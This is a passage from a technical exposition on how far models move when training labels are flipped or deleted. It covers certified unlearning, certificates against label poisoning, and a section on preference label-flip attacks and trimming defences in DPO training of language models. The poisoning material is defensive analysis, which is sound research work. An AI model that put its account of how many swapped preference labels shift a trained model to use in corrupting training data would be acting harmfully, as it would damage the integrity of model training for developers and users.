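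Lowering the label by $t$ adds the linear term $\frac{t}{n}\,w\cdot x$ to the objective, which moves the minimum. Deleting the example gives the same minimum as $t = 1 - p_-$, and flipping its label corresponds to $t = 1$. By the gradient proof, the minimum moves at most $t\|x\|/(\lambda n)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1.

With 10,000 emails, $p_-$ is usually close to $p$, the probability the filter gives the email after training on it. The table uses $p$ and shows each change in the gradient sum as a multiple of $\|x\|$.

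| Margin | Deletion | Flip | Flip divided by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 1 | 404 |

The top row describes an email with a wrong label that the filter has not learned to fit. Deleting the email moves the filter nearly as much as correcting its label.

If the engineer keeps $\lambda$ fixed instead of the total penalty, deletion also adds $\lambda w_S$ to the push. This term has norm at most 0.037 in the running example. For an email with $\|x\| = 1$ and margin 4, the push from deletion is then at most 0.055, and the push from a flip is still at least 18 times as large.

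The worst-case bound can be loose for a deletion because the example's gradient is small, because the data add curvature, or both. For a flip under logistic loss, the gradient change is small only if the input has a small norm, so curvature is the main reason the bound is loose.

### Per-instance sensitivity and privacy

Wang's *Per-instance Differential Privacy* defines the quantity that a delete-and-retrain experiment measures. This quantity, per-instance sensitivity, is the distance between the model trained on a particular dataset and the model trained on that dataset plus a particular example. Local sensitivity fixes the dataset but not the example. Per-instance differential privacy requires the usual privacy inequality, in both directions, only for one particular dataset and one particular example. Each person in a dataset then has their own $\varepsilon$, and the largest of these over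 all datasets and people is the $\varepsilon$ of ordinary differential privacy.

For squared loss the distance has a simple form. With $A = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}$ and the total penalty held fixed, deleting example $i$ moves the ridge model by exactly

$$|y_i - \hat y_i|\,\|Ax_i\|,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for $x_i$ from the model trained without it. A label change moves it by $|y_i'-y_i|\,\|Ax_i\|$, so only the first factor differs. If the model without the example predicts a rating to within 0.1, changing that rating from 1 to $-1$ moves the model 20 times as far as deleting it.

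Wang compared the three levels of detail in a simulation of ridge regression with inputs of norm 1, labels clipped to $[-1,1]$ and Gaussian noise on the trained parameters. With the dataset fixed, the largest $\varepsilon$ for any example that could be added was about a sixth of the ordinary $\varepsilon$. For the people in the dataset, $\varepsilon$ was less than a tenth of the ordinary value. An example with a flipped label belongs with the examples that could be added, because its new label may be far from the model's prediction.

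Wang warns that a person's $\varepsilon$ contains information about the whole dataset, so the data holder can calculate it but should not publish it or even show it to that person.

### Early measurements on handwritten digits

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, made an early comparison of worst-case, data-dependent and true values. They trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST. Their objective differs from the one here only by an overall factor of $n$, so $\lambda$ has the same meaning. To delete a digit, they took one Newton step on the remaining data, then measured the gradient that remained. This gradient would be zero if the step had exactly reached the retrained model.

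Their worst-case bound on this leftover gradient was several orders of magnitude above a bound calculated from the actual data, which was itself far above the true value. These gaps concern the error of the Newton step, and they are larger than the gap for the model's movement because the leftover gradient scales with the square of that movement. A movement bound that is 100 times too large therefore produces a leftover-gradient bound that is 10,000 times too large. In the running example, their worst-case formula gives a bound of 100 on the leftover gradient, although the gradient before any correction is at most 1.04.

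Guo and colleagues also ranked the training digits by the length of the Newton step, which estimates how far deletion moves the model. The longest steps came from oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the shortest came from digits that looked typical.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) later extended the method from deleted examples to corrected features and labels. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) kept the method but replaced its worst-case bounds with bounds that hold with high probability.

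### Per-example noise on room photographs

The most detailed measurements come from *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026). They set the noise for certified unlearning for each deletion request according to how much the deleted example influenced training.

Their main experiment predicts depth in indoor photographs from NYU-Depth V2, which includes measured distances. They split each of 150 training photographs into 256 patches, which gave 38,400 examples. DINOv2, an image model whose weights they left unchanged, turned each patch into 1,536 features. They trained ridge regression on these features with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the averaged form, using 800 steps of gradient descent with a little noise. To unlearn, they ran 80 more steps on the remaining patches, adding more noise than in training.

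A single noise level large enough for all 38,400 patches was a median of 11 times the level calculated for each patch individually. It was at least twice the individual level for all but 433 patches (98.9%) and at least ten times for 56%. This comparison understates the gap, because a uniform level that covered every possible dataset would have to be higher.

The model remained usable with individual noise but not with uniform noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the typical error after unlearning was 3.0 m with uniform noise, for depths under 10 m. With individual noise, the median error over all deletion requests was 0.61 m.

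The size of the noise can reveal how influential the deleted patch was. Benarroch and colleagues suggest rounding the noise size up to one of a few public levels. With seven levels, each double the last, the chosen level reveals less than three bits, and rounding at most doubles the noise.

In this experiment, a patch's gradient norm is $\|x\|$ times the prediction error in metres. If someone changed a patch's recorded depth by one metre instead of deleting the patch, the gradient would change by $\|x\|$ times one metre, whatever the prediction error. Individual calibration would then gain only from differences in the length of the feature vectors and, if it took curvature into account, from differences in curvature.

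### Retraining on CIFAR-10

Benarroch and colleagues checked their bounds by retraining in the same paper's appendix. They trained softmax regression on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 769 DINOv2 features per image including a constant. They set $\lambda = 0.01$ in the averaged form and ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent without noise, starting from zero. The model reached 98.1% test accuracy.

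Their bound uses the step-by-step argument for gradient descent with a constant step size, here with a shrinkage factor of $c = 0.99935$, but replaces $L$ with the deleted image's gradient norm at each step. Summing the contributions of all 1,000 steps gives one bound per image, and recording it adds almost no overhead to training.

They then retrained without each of eight images, chosen from different positions in the ranking of the bounds. The movements below, in units of 0.001, are each bound divided by the reported ratio.

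| Position in the ranking | Measured movement | Bound | Bound divided by movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.036 | 0.092 | 2.58 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.271 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.585 | 1.86 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 6.80 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 9.6 | 16.4 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 36 | 49.3 | 1.37 |
| Highest | 71 | 94.1 | 1.32 |

The measured movement varies about 2,000-fold, and the individual bound is at most 2.6 times the measured movement. A uniform bound based on the worst image at each step is 161 times the individual bound at the median, so it overstates the median image's movement by a factor of about 300.

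Nearly all of this variation comes from how well the model fits each label. Across the training set, the rank correlation between the bound and the probability the model assigns to wrong classes is 0.98. The bounds for the 173 misclassified training images are all within a factor of 2.2 of the uniform bound.

Label changes remove that source of variation, because under softmax loss they alter the gradient by $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$ at every step, however well the model fits the image. For an image of typical length, about 28 after feature standardisation, the step-by-step bound would be about 0.094, against 0.0006 for the median deletion. If the slack were similar to the measured 1.3 to 2.6, a changed label would move the model by between 0.036 and 0.072, more than 100 times as far as the median deletion. The uniform bound would then be only a few times too large.

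After 1,000 steps, a gap in a direction where only the penalty adds curvature can keep up to 52% of its size. Training therefore stopped well short of the minimum, and this experiment does not test the bound for exact minimisers. With training to convergence, the bound for a label change on a typical image would roughly double. The movement would grow less in directions where the data add substantial curvature, because the weights settle early there, so the slack would probably be larger than in the table.

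### Relabelling against removal

Comparable measurements of distance against the bound are hard to find for single flips. The nearest evidence consists of counts of examples rather than distances. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) looks for the smallest set of training examples whose relabelling would change one prediction. It uses logistic regression with the same L2 penalty as the running example.

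In one experiment, 30% of the training labels were flipped and a model was trained on the result. For a selection of test examples that this model got wrong, the table gives the average estimated number of training examples that would have to be relabelled, or removed, to reverse the prediction. The removal figures come from the better of two methods.

| Dataset | Remove | Relabel | Remove divided by relabel |
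|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 72.6 | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| Movie reviews | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Hate speech | 125.2 | 64.0 | 2.0 |

Logistic loss gives a ratio of 2 for examples with a margin near zero. The ratio of 55 applies to examples that the model fits well, which an algorithm searching for influential deletions is unlikely to choose. Relabelling therefore has a much smaller advantage over removal for the most influential examples than for typical ones.

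Yang and colleagues found their sets with influence functions, so these counts are partly estimates. They separately relabelled the sets and retrained the model. The prediction changed in 51% to 87% of the cases where the algorithm had found a set, depending on the dataset and features.

### A retraining check for one flipped label

Anyone with a convex model can measure how loose the bound is by flipping a label, retraining, and dividing the distance the model moves by the bound. The main risk is that the solver's error can be larger than the movement.

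If both training runs stop at a gradient norm of $g$, each model lies within $g/\lambda$ of its exact minimum, so the measured distance is wrong by at most $2g/\lambda$. The table compares this maximum error with the movement of about 0.017 expected for the spam filter with random labels.

| Gradient norm at the end of training | Largest error in the distance | Share of the expected movement |
|---|---|---|
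| $10^{-4}$ | 0.2 | about 1,200% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.002 | 12% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00002 | 0.1% |

A loose solver tolerance can also make the measured movement zero. Flipping one label creates a gradient of norm 0.0001 at the old model, so a solver that starts there and stops once the gradient norm is at most 0.0001 returns the old model unchanged.

The NYU-Depth experiment shows how long convergence can take. Benarroch and colleagues report a gradient norm of 452 after 1,000 steps, 1.06 after 5,000, and 0.47 after both 10,000 and 20,000. Dividing these by their summed penalty strength of 3,840 gives the model's maximum distance from its optimum, which is 0.12, 0.0003 and 0.0001 respectively. The patches' average gradient norms range from 3.6 to 254, so deleting a patch should move the model by at most about 0.001 to 0.07. After 1,000 steps, the model could therefore be further from its optimum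 than any single deletion would move it. They ran most of their calculations in single precision, which may be why the gradient stopped shrinking at 0.47.

Randomness in training is another source of error. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, retrained models on neighbouring datasets and with different random seeds, which set the order in which training visits the examples. Changing the seed almost always moved the parameters more than changing one example did, even for logistic regression. The theoretical sensitivity of this training method was also too large, by a factor of at least five on one of their four datasets.

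For the spam filter, the check has five steps:

1. Penalise the intercept, use double precision, and choose a solver that processes all emails at every step.
2. Train until the gradient norm is below $10^{-8}$, and save the parameters.
3. Flip the label of one email $x_i$, retrain to the same tolerance, and measure the distance between the two parameter vectors.
4. Divide the distance by $\|x_i\|/(\lambda n)$, and divide the possible solver error by the same number.
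5. Restore the label, delete the email instead, and repeat the measurement.

The synthetic emails with features of $\pm1/\sqrt{50}$ give a reference point. The formulas behind their flip distances also predict how far a deletion moves the model:

| Labels | Distance after a flip | Divided by the bound of 0.1 | Distance after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.0083 |
| Set by the first feature | 0.034 | 0.34 | 0.0037 |

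When labels are more predictable, flipping a label moves the model further, but deleting an example moves it less. An engineer who measured only deletions would therefore conclude that the filter with predictable labels is the more stable of the two.

If the ratio exceeds 1 by more than the solver error, the setup breaks an assumption. Likely causes are an unpenalised intercept or a program that defines $\lambda$ differently. If the ratio is well below 1, it is worth comparing the measured distance with the influence estimate for a flip, $\|H^{-1}x_i\|/n$, where $H$ is the Hessian at the trained model. *DIVINE* (2021) derives this kind of estimate for flipped labels. If the two match, curvature from the data explains why the model moved less than the worst case.

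A random sample of 300 emails has a 95% chance of including at least one of the most influential 1%, but it can easily miss the single most influential email. Calculating $\|H^{-1}x_i\|$ for all 10,000 emails takes one matrix inversion, and the engineer can then retrain for the few with the largest values. *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling* (2017) uses sampled sensitivities to set the noise for a privacy guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because sampling can miss rare datasets on which the model moves further.

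## Many changed labels and guarantees on predictions

An engineer who suspects bad labels usually suspects hundreds of them. For $k$ flips under logistic loss the movement bound is $k/(\lambda n)$, while no two trained filters can be more than $2\sqrt{2\log 2/\lambda}$ apart. The bound becomes vacuous once it exceeds this distance, which happens when

$$\frac{k}{n} > 2\sqrt{2\log 2}\,\sqrt{\lambda} \approx 2.35\sqrt\lambda.$$

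For the spam filter the threshold is 745 flips, or 7.5% of the labels.

| $\lambda$ | Largest distance between two trained filters | Bound for one flip | Flips at which the bound is vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 235 | 1 | 236 |
| 0.001 | 74.5 | 0.1 | 745 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 0.01 | 2,355 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.001 | 7,447 |

If $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as Hardt and Recht suggest, the tolerable fraction of bad labels falls as the dataset grows. With a million emails, $\lambda$ would be 0.0001, and the bound would become vacuous once 2.4% of the labels were bad. Knowing the trained vector also lowers the threshold. The filter whose labels follow the first feature has norm 15, so no other filter is more than 52.3 away from it, and 523 flips are enough to make the bound vacuous.

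### When the pushes add up

Flipping a set of labels shifts the gradient of the objective by $1/n$ times the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the flipped emails. The bound assumes that this sum has length $k$, which is true only if all the terms have norm 1 and point in the same direction. The table shows the effect of 745 flips among the synthetic emails, which have 50 features of $\pm1/\sqrt{50}$, and among a group of identical emails.

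| Which 745 labels flip | Length of the sum | Approximate movement |
|---|---|---|
| Random emails, random labels | 27 | 0.45 |
| Random emails, labels set by the first feature | 109 | 3.3 |
| Identical emails, all labelled spam | 745 | 6.3 |
| Worst case in the bound | 745 | 74.5 |

When the labels are random, the pushes from $k$ flipped labels mostly cancel, and their sum grows like $\sqrt k$. When the labels are predictable, every flip pushes against the one feature that carries the signal, so part of the sum grows in proportion to $k$ even though the flips are random.

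In the third row the pushes all point in the same direction, but the model moves only a twelfth as far as the bound allows. This is because the 745 identical emails, whose input is perpendicular to all the others, also add curvature to the loss along their shared direction. The filter's score for these emails changes from 3.13 before the flip to $-3.13$ afterwards.

Honest mistakes shift the model in similar directions when they have a common cause, such as a labeller who misreads one newsletter template. An adversary who can choose which labels to change will get a longer sum than random changes would, but the inputs limit its length. If the inputs point in many different directions, no choice of $k$ emails gives a sum of length close to $k$.

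### How many labels a given change requires

The same geometry gives lower limits on the number of labels that must change before training produces a particular model $w^\dagger$. The shifts from the flipped labels have to cancel the gradient of the clean objective at $w^\dagger$, so their sum must have length $G = n\|\nabla F_S(w^\dagger)\|$. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives three necessary conditions from this for language-model preferences. Applied to the spam filter, they are:

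- **Length.** Each shift has norm at most 1, so $k \ge G$.
- **Singular value.** The sum of $k$ shifts has length at most $s\sqrt k$, where $s$ is the largest singular value of the input matrix, so $k \ge (G/s)^2$.
- **Coherence.** If no two shifts have a cosine above $c$ in absolute value, then $G^2 \le k + c\,k(k-1)$.

How many labels must change before the filter with predictable labels becomes the zero vector, which gives every email a score of 0? The gradient at zero has norm 0.0707, so $G = 707$.

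| Argument | Labels that must change, at least |
|---|---|
| Movement bound, $\lambda n$ times the distance of 15.1 | 151 |
| Length | 708 |
| Coherence, with $c \approx 0.76$ for random emails | about 810 |
| Singular value, with $s = 14.1$ | 2,500 |
| Exact answer | 5,000 |

The exact answer is half the labels, because the filter is zero only if the mean operator $\mu$ is zero. The movement bound gives the weakest limit because it uses only the penalty's curvature. Coherence does little better than length here because it depends on the single most similar pair among 10,000 emails. A change that these conditions fail to rule out may still be impossible, and deciding whether some set of flips achieves it is NP-hard in general.

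### From parameters to predictions

Users care about whether a particular email ends up in the right folder. Moving the parameters by $r$ changes the score of an input $x$ by at most $r\|x\|$, so a prediction cannot change as long as

$$|w_S\cdot x| > \|x\|\cdot r.$$

With $r = k/(\lambda n)$, this is a certificate, a proof that no choice of $k$ flipped labels changes the prediction. An email of norm 1 with a score of 3 keeps its prediction under any 29 flips. No score can exceed 37.2, so this method cannot certify a prediction against more than 372 flips, half the number at which the movement bound becomes vacuous.

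The certificate is conservative for three reasons. It ignores the curvature from the data, it assumes that the changed labels all push the model in the same direction, and it assumes that the model moves directly against the test email. Most of a typical movement is nearly perpendicular to any one email and barely affects its score. A method that works with predictions from the start can avoid all three problems.

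### When each label contributes a fixed amount

Ridge regression is the easiest case because its score for a test input is a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ whose coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on the labels. Flipping a label of $\pm1$ only reverses the sign of its term.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find exactly how many label flips a prediction can withstand. Let $a_i$ be the contribution of label $i$, counted as positive if it supports the current prediction, and let $A$ be the sum of all contributions. Flipping a set of labels lowers the total by twice the sum of their contributions, so the prediction changes only if the flipped contributions add up to more than $A/2$. The $k$ largest contributions have the largest sum of any $k$, so adding contributions from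 largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $A/2$ gives the smallest number of flips that can change the prediction. The certified radius is one fewer. For example, if the contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and $-0.1$, the total is 1, so the flipped contributions must add up to more than 0.5. The largest is 0.4 and the two largest add up to 0.7, so changing the prediction takes two flips and the radius is 1.

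The spam filter with squared loss shows how much the exact method gains. If the emails are evenly spread and the labels follow the first feature, a typical email has a score of 0.95. The four certificates below all apply to that prediction.

| Certificate | Flips the prediction provably survives |
|---|---|
| Linear movement bound, $2k/(\lambda n)$ | 4 |
| Square-root movement bound, $\sqrt{k/(\lambda n)}$ | 9 |
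| Movement bound with the data's exact curvature | 99 |
| Largest contributions first | about 300 |

Even with the exact curvature, the movement bound covers the case where the pushes from all $k$ flipped emails line up with the test email. But the influence is spread over thousands of emails, and the 300 most influential together have only half the influence needed to reverse the score completely.

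The method also works for kernel regression, which replaces inner products between inputs with a kernel, a function that measures their similarity. The weights become $(Q + \lambda' I)^{-1}q$, where $Q$ holds the kernel values between training inputs, $q$ holds those between the test input and the training inputs, and $\lambda'$ corresponds to $n\lambda$ in the averaged form. With several classes, the method fits one regression per class. Relabelling an example from the predicted class to a rival then counts twice towards closing the gap between their scores, because it lowers one and raises the other.

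### When the contributions depend on the labels

A support vector machine also predicts with a weighted sum of labels, but its weights are learned in training and change when the labels do. Flipping one label can change the weight of every other example, so sorting the contributions no longer gives the right answer.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solved this case with a method called LabelCert. The outer level of their problem chooses the labels that most damage one prediction, and the inner level trains the model on those labels. The inner problem is convex, so its optimality conditions can replace it. LabelCert then uses auxiliary variables to replace every product of unknowns with linear constraints. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables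 must be 0 or 1, and a standard solver can find its exact optimum. If the score at that optimum still has its original sign, no allowed choice of labels can flip the prediction.

The certificate is exact for any support vector machine without an intercept, including a linear one with an L2 penalty. It also holds approximately for very wide neural networks. As a network's width grows to infinity, training it on hinge loss with a penalty on the last layer becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine with the neural tangent kernel. At finite width, the outputs of the two models differ by an amount that shrinks as the width grows.

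Most of the experiments used graph neural networks, which classify items such as research papers using the links between them. On a two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, flipping one label put many predictions at risk. The most robust network correctly classified 79% of the test papers with a guarantee that flipping any one label would not change the prediction. The figure was 23% for a network that ignored the links.

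These figures come from certifying each test paper separately, which lets the adversary choose a different flip for every paper. In practice the model is trained once, on a single set of labels, so a collective certificate counts how many predictions survive the worst such set. For a standard graph network it guaranteed 86% of predictions against one flip, 56% against two and 47% against three. At four flips the separate certificates guaranteed nothing, while the collective certificate still covered more than 40% for every network in the comparison. A fifth flip lowered the guaranteed share by only 0.8 percentage points for two of the networks, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know why the share levels off.

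LabelCert's main limit is the time needed to solve its program, which has three binary variables per training label. This time can grow exponentially, so LabelCert is practical only up to a few hundred labels.

### How a strong penalty makes exact certificates cheap

Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed this obstacle for strongly regularised models with a method called ScaLabelCert. The weights in a support vector machine lie between 0 and $C$, the constant that multiplies the summed loss. If

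$$C\,\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1,$$

then raising any weight never makes the training objective worse, whatever the labels. Every weight therefore sits at its maximum $C$, the contributions are fixed again, and sorting gives the exact answer.

The averaged form of the condition requires $\lambda$ to be at least the largest average absolute kernel value between one training example and the rest. For the spam filter with evenly spread emails this is about 0.11, whereas van Rooyen and colleagues require $\lambda \ge 1$. Either value makes the penalty strong enough to keep every training score in the range where the hinge loss is linear. The filter's actual $\lambda$ of 0.001 is about a hundred times too small, so the shortcut would not apply.

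On CIFAR-10, the method certified that some test predictions would not change even if 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels (2%) were flipped. It used features from a network trained without labels, and the guarantee assumes these features are trustworthy. Accuracy stayed competitive with the accuracy at larger values of $C$.

Kernel regression has no such condition on the penalty, but it needs the inverse of the full kernel matrix. For CIFAR-10 that matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified an undivided kernel regression only on a smaller task, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST.

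Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared their certificates with those from a method by Sosnin and colleagues, which tracks a range containing every parameter vector that the allowed label flips could produce at each training step. The method uses relaxations that make the range wider than necessary, and each step starts from the previous range, so the excess accumulates. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the bounds become vacuous within a few training iterations, especially with many classes. Even when they trained only a single linear layer on CIFAR-10 for two passes over the data, this method certified much less than ScaLabelCert at every clipping threshold they tried.

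### Splitting the data and voting

A different defence divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and predicts by majority vote. Each flipped label can affect only one model. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for spam and 300 against, about 200 models must switch sides to change the result, so the prediction survives about 200 flips. The proof does not require convexity or a penalty. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this defence, with 1,000 parts, guarantees 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 392 flips.

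The number of models limits the guarantee, because the result of a vote among 1,000 models cannot be guaranteed if more than 500 of them change. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each model fewer labels. On Cora-ML, which has seven classes, Gosch and colleagues found that 281 parts leave an average of four labels each. Using 80 parts already reduced accuracy from 79% without splitting to about 40%. They recover some of the lost accuracy by letting each model generate extra labels from its own part, so each original label still affects only one model.

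The voting proof assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, drops this assumption. It first computes how many flips it takes to move each model's vote to each class. Finding the fewest flips that overturn the majority is then a form of knapsack problem, solvable in time proportional to the square of the number of models. The table gives the number of flips that the median correct prediction survives for strongly regularised kernel regression.

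| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\lambda' = 100$ | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST, $\lambda' = 0.1$ | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) |

Whether splitting the training data helps depends on the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda' = 0.01$, a few flips could change any one model, and the certified number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed somewhere between $\lambda' = 1$ and $\lambda' = 5$. Splitting hurts a model that is already stable because each part has fewer labels to share the influence. On the MNIST task with 1s and 7s, a single regularised model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's was zero.

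Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) show in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* that defences without certificates can also raise accuracy under attack. However, these defences give no guarantee against untested attacks.

### Preference labels in language-model training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* analyses a simplified, log-linear model, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi}$, where $\psi$ is a fixed feature vector of norm at most 1 for that prompt and answer. The loss is a logistic loss on $v$, the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. Swapping which answer is marked as better shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, where $\beta$ is a constant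 in the loss, and this shift doesn't depend on $\theta$.

The length of this shift, $\beta\|v\|$, is the same whichever answer is marked as better. A defender can therefore compute before training how much each swap could matter, without knowing which pairs someone has swapped. The paper's first defence, Trim-$K$, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest shifts, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of swaps. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

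Let $\delta$ be the largest shift that remains after trimming $K$ of $N$ pairs, and $\Sigma_K$ the sum of the shifts removed. However the swaps are chosen, the model trained on the trimmed data stays close to the one that ordinary DPO would have learned from clean data:

$$\|\theta_{\text{attacked}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}\| \le \frac{\Delta}{\mu}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{K\delta + \Sigma_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

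The first part of $\Delta$ accounts for discarding good data, and the second for swaps that remain after trimming. The curvature $\mu$ comes from the remaining data. The guarantee holds after any number of training steps, provided that the parameters stay within a distance $R$ of their starting point. Without curvature, the model's movement would have no such limit, since a constant push could move it a little further at every step.

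The guarantee is vacuous in the paper's main experiment, which used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 384 features and $K = 48{,}000$. If the features span all 384 dimensions, $\mu$ is at most $\delta^2/1{,}536$, because the data's curvature is spread over that many directions. The surviving swaps alone then add at least $658/\delta$ to the bound, which is at least 329 because $\delta$ cannot exceed 2 when $\beta = 1$. The paper converts the bound on distance into a bound on the KL divergence between the models' answer probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are identical. A distance of 329 gives a limit of about 54,000, whereas the measured divergence without any defence was 0.155.

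Adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, which pulls the model towards its starting point $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, changes the bound to

$$\frac{\Delta + \lambda R}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature, but it also biases the model away from the clean model, which was trained without one. The new bound is a weighted average of $\Delta/\mu$ and $R$, so the penalty tightens the bound only if $\Delta/\mu$ was larger than $R$, and never to below $R$. If the clean model had the same penalty, the bias term would disappear and the bound would be $\Delta/(\mu+\lambda)$. The paper used $\lambda = 0.001$, which multiplies the curvature by at least 2.5 if $\delta = 1$.

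The experiments swapped 30% of the training pairs, which the paper describes as a severe stress test. The metric was KL divergence from the model trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Where the swaps fall | Training method | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the largest shifts | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
| | Trimming | 0.018 |
| Pairs chosen to reach a target model | DPO with the L2 penalty | 0.130 |
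| | Soft trimming with the penalty | 0.123 |
| | Trimming with the penalty | 0.118 |

When the swaps fell on the pairs with the largest shifts, trimming removed exactly the corrupted data, and adding the penalty made the results worse. When the swaps were spread more widely, trimming improved on the penalty alone by only 9%.

On three preference datasets, both defences with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the pairs were swapped. With fewer swaps, discarding data and pulling the model towards its starting point could harm it more than the attack did. The guarantee does not apply if $K$ is smaller than the true number of swaps, but a much larger $K$ makes the defence discard good comparisons unnecessarily.

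## Neural networks, where the assumption fails

Every bound so far assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters. A neural network with two or more trained layers breaks this assumption, because the weights of one layer multiply the weights of the next. The L2 penalty, or weight decay, still adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, but the objective is strongly convex only if any negative curvature in the loss is smaller in magnitude than $\lambda$.

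### A network with two weights

Take a network with a constant input of 1, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. If its two weights are $u$ and $v$, it predicts $uv$. With squared loss and a single label $y$, the objective and its Hessian are

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac12(uv-y)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2), \qquad \nabla^2F = \begin{pmatrix} v^2+\lambda & 2uv-y\\ 2uv-y & u^2+\lambda\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $y = 1$, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $\lambda+1$ and $\lambda-1$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the curvature is $-0.999$ in the direction where $u$ and $v$ increase equally, so the origin is a saddle point. The objective has two minima, at $u = v = \sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $u = v = -\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. Both give the prediction $1-\lambda$.

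| $\lambda$ | Smallest curvature at the origin | Prediction (label is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty strong enough to remove the negative curvature at the origin also makes the network predict zero. Even then, the objective isn't convex everywhere. At $u = v = t$, the curvature in the direction where $u$ rises and $v$ falls is $\lambda + 1 - t^2$, which is negative for large enough $t$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. The objective is convex over all weight vectors of norm up to $r$ only if $\lambda$ is at least $1 + r^2/2$.

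The movement bound fails here. Suppose the label is 0, so the only minimum is the origin, and the label then changes to 1. The gradient of the new objective at the origin is still zero, so the gradient proof would imply that the model does not move, but the new minima are 1.41 away. Retraining can also move the model when the data stay the same, because the two minima for $y=1$ are 2.83 apart and which one training reaches depends on the starting point.

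In a linear model with squared or logistic loss, changing a label adds a linear function of the parameters to the objective, so it changes the gradient but not the Hessian. In this network, changing $y$ to $y'$ adds $(y-y')\,uv$, which also changes the Hessian.

### What the penalty still guarantees

If the loss is not convex but each example's gradient still has norm at most $L$, the minima can be much further apart. At any minimum of the objective, $\lambda w$ equals minus the average loss gradient, so $\|w\| \le L/\lambda$ and any two minima are at most $2L/\lambda$ apart. This bound is $n$ times the convex one, so with the spam filter's constants it is 2,000 instead of 0.2.

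No better bound follows from these assumptions. The loss $-|w|$ has $L = 1$, and with the penalty its minima are at $1/\lambda$ and $-1/\lambda$, so two training runs on identical data can end up $2/\lambda$ apart. The convex bound has a factor of $1/n$ because the examples that the two datasets share never push the models apart, which is no longer guaranteed when the loss is non-convex.

### Counting training steps

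*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds the movement by analysing the training procedure instead of the minimum. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which picks a random example at each step and moves the weights a small distance against that example's loss gradient. The paper compares two runs that start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order, but whose datasets differ in one example.

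When both runs use a shared example, the step multiplies the distance between them by a factor that depends on the loss. When they use the changed example, which happens with probability $1/n$, the step adds at most $2\eta_tL$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Let $\beta$ be the most a loss gradient can change per unit of distance.

- **Convex.** The factor is at most 1 if $\eta_t \le 2/\beta$, so the distance grows only when the changed example comes up.
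- **Strongly convex.** The factor is below 1, so each step shrinks the existing gap.
- **Non-convex.** The factor can be as large as $1+\eta_t\beta$, so the shared examples can widen the gap.

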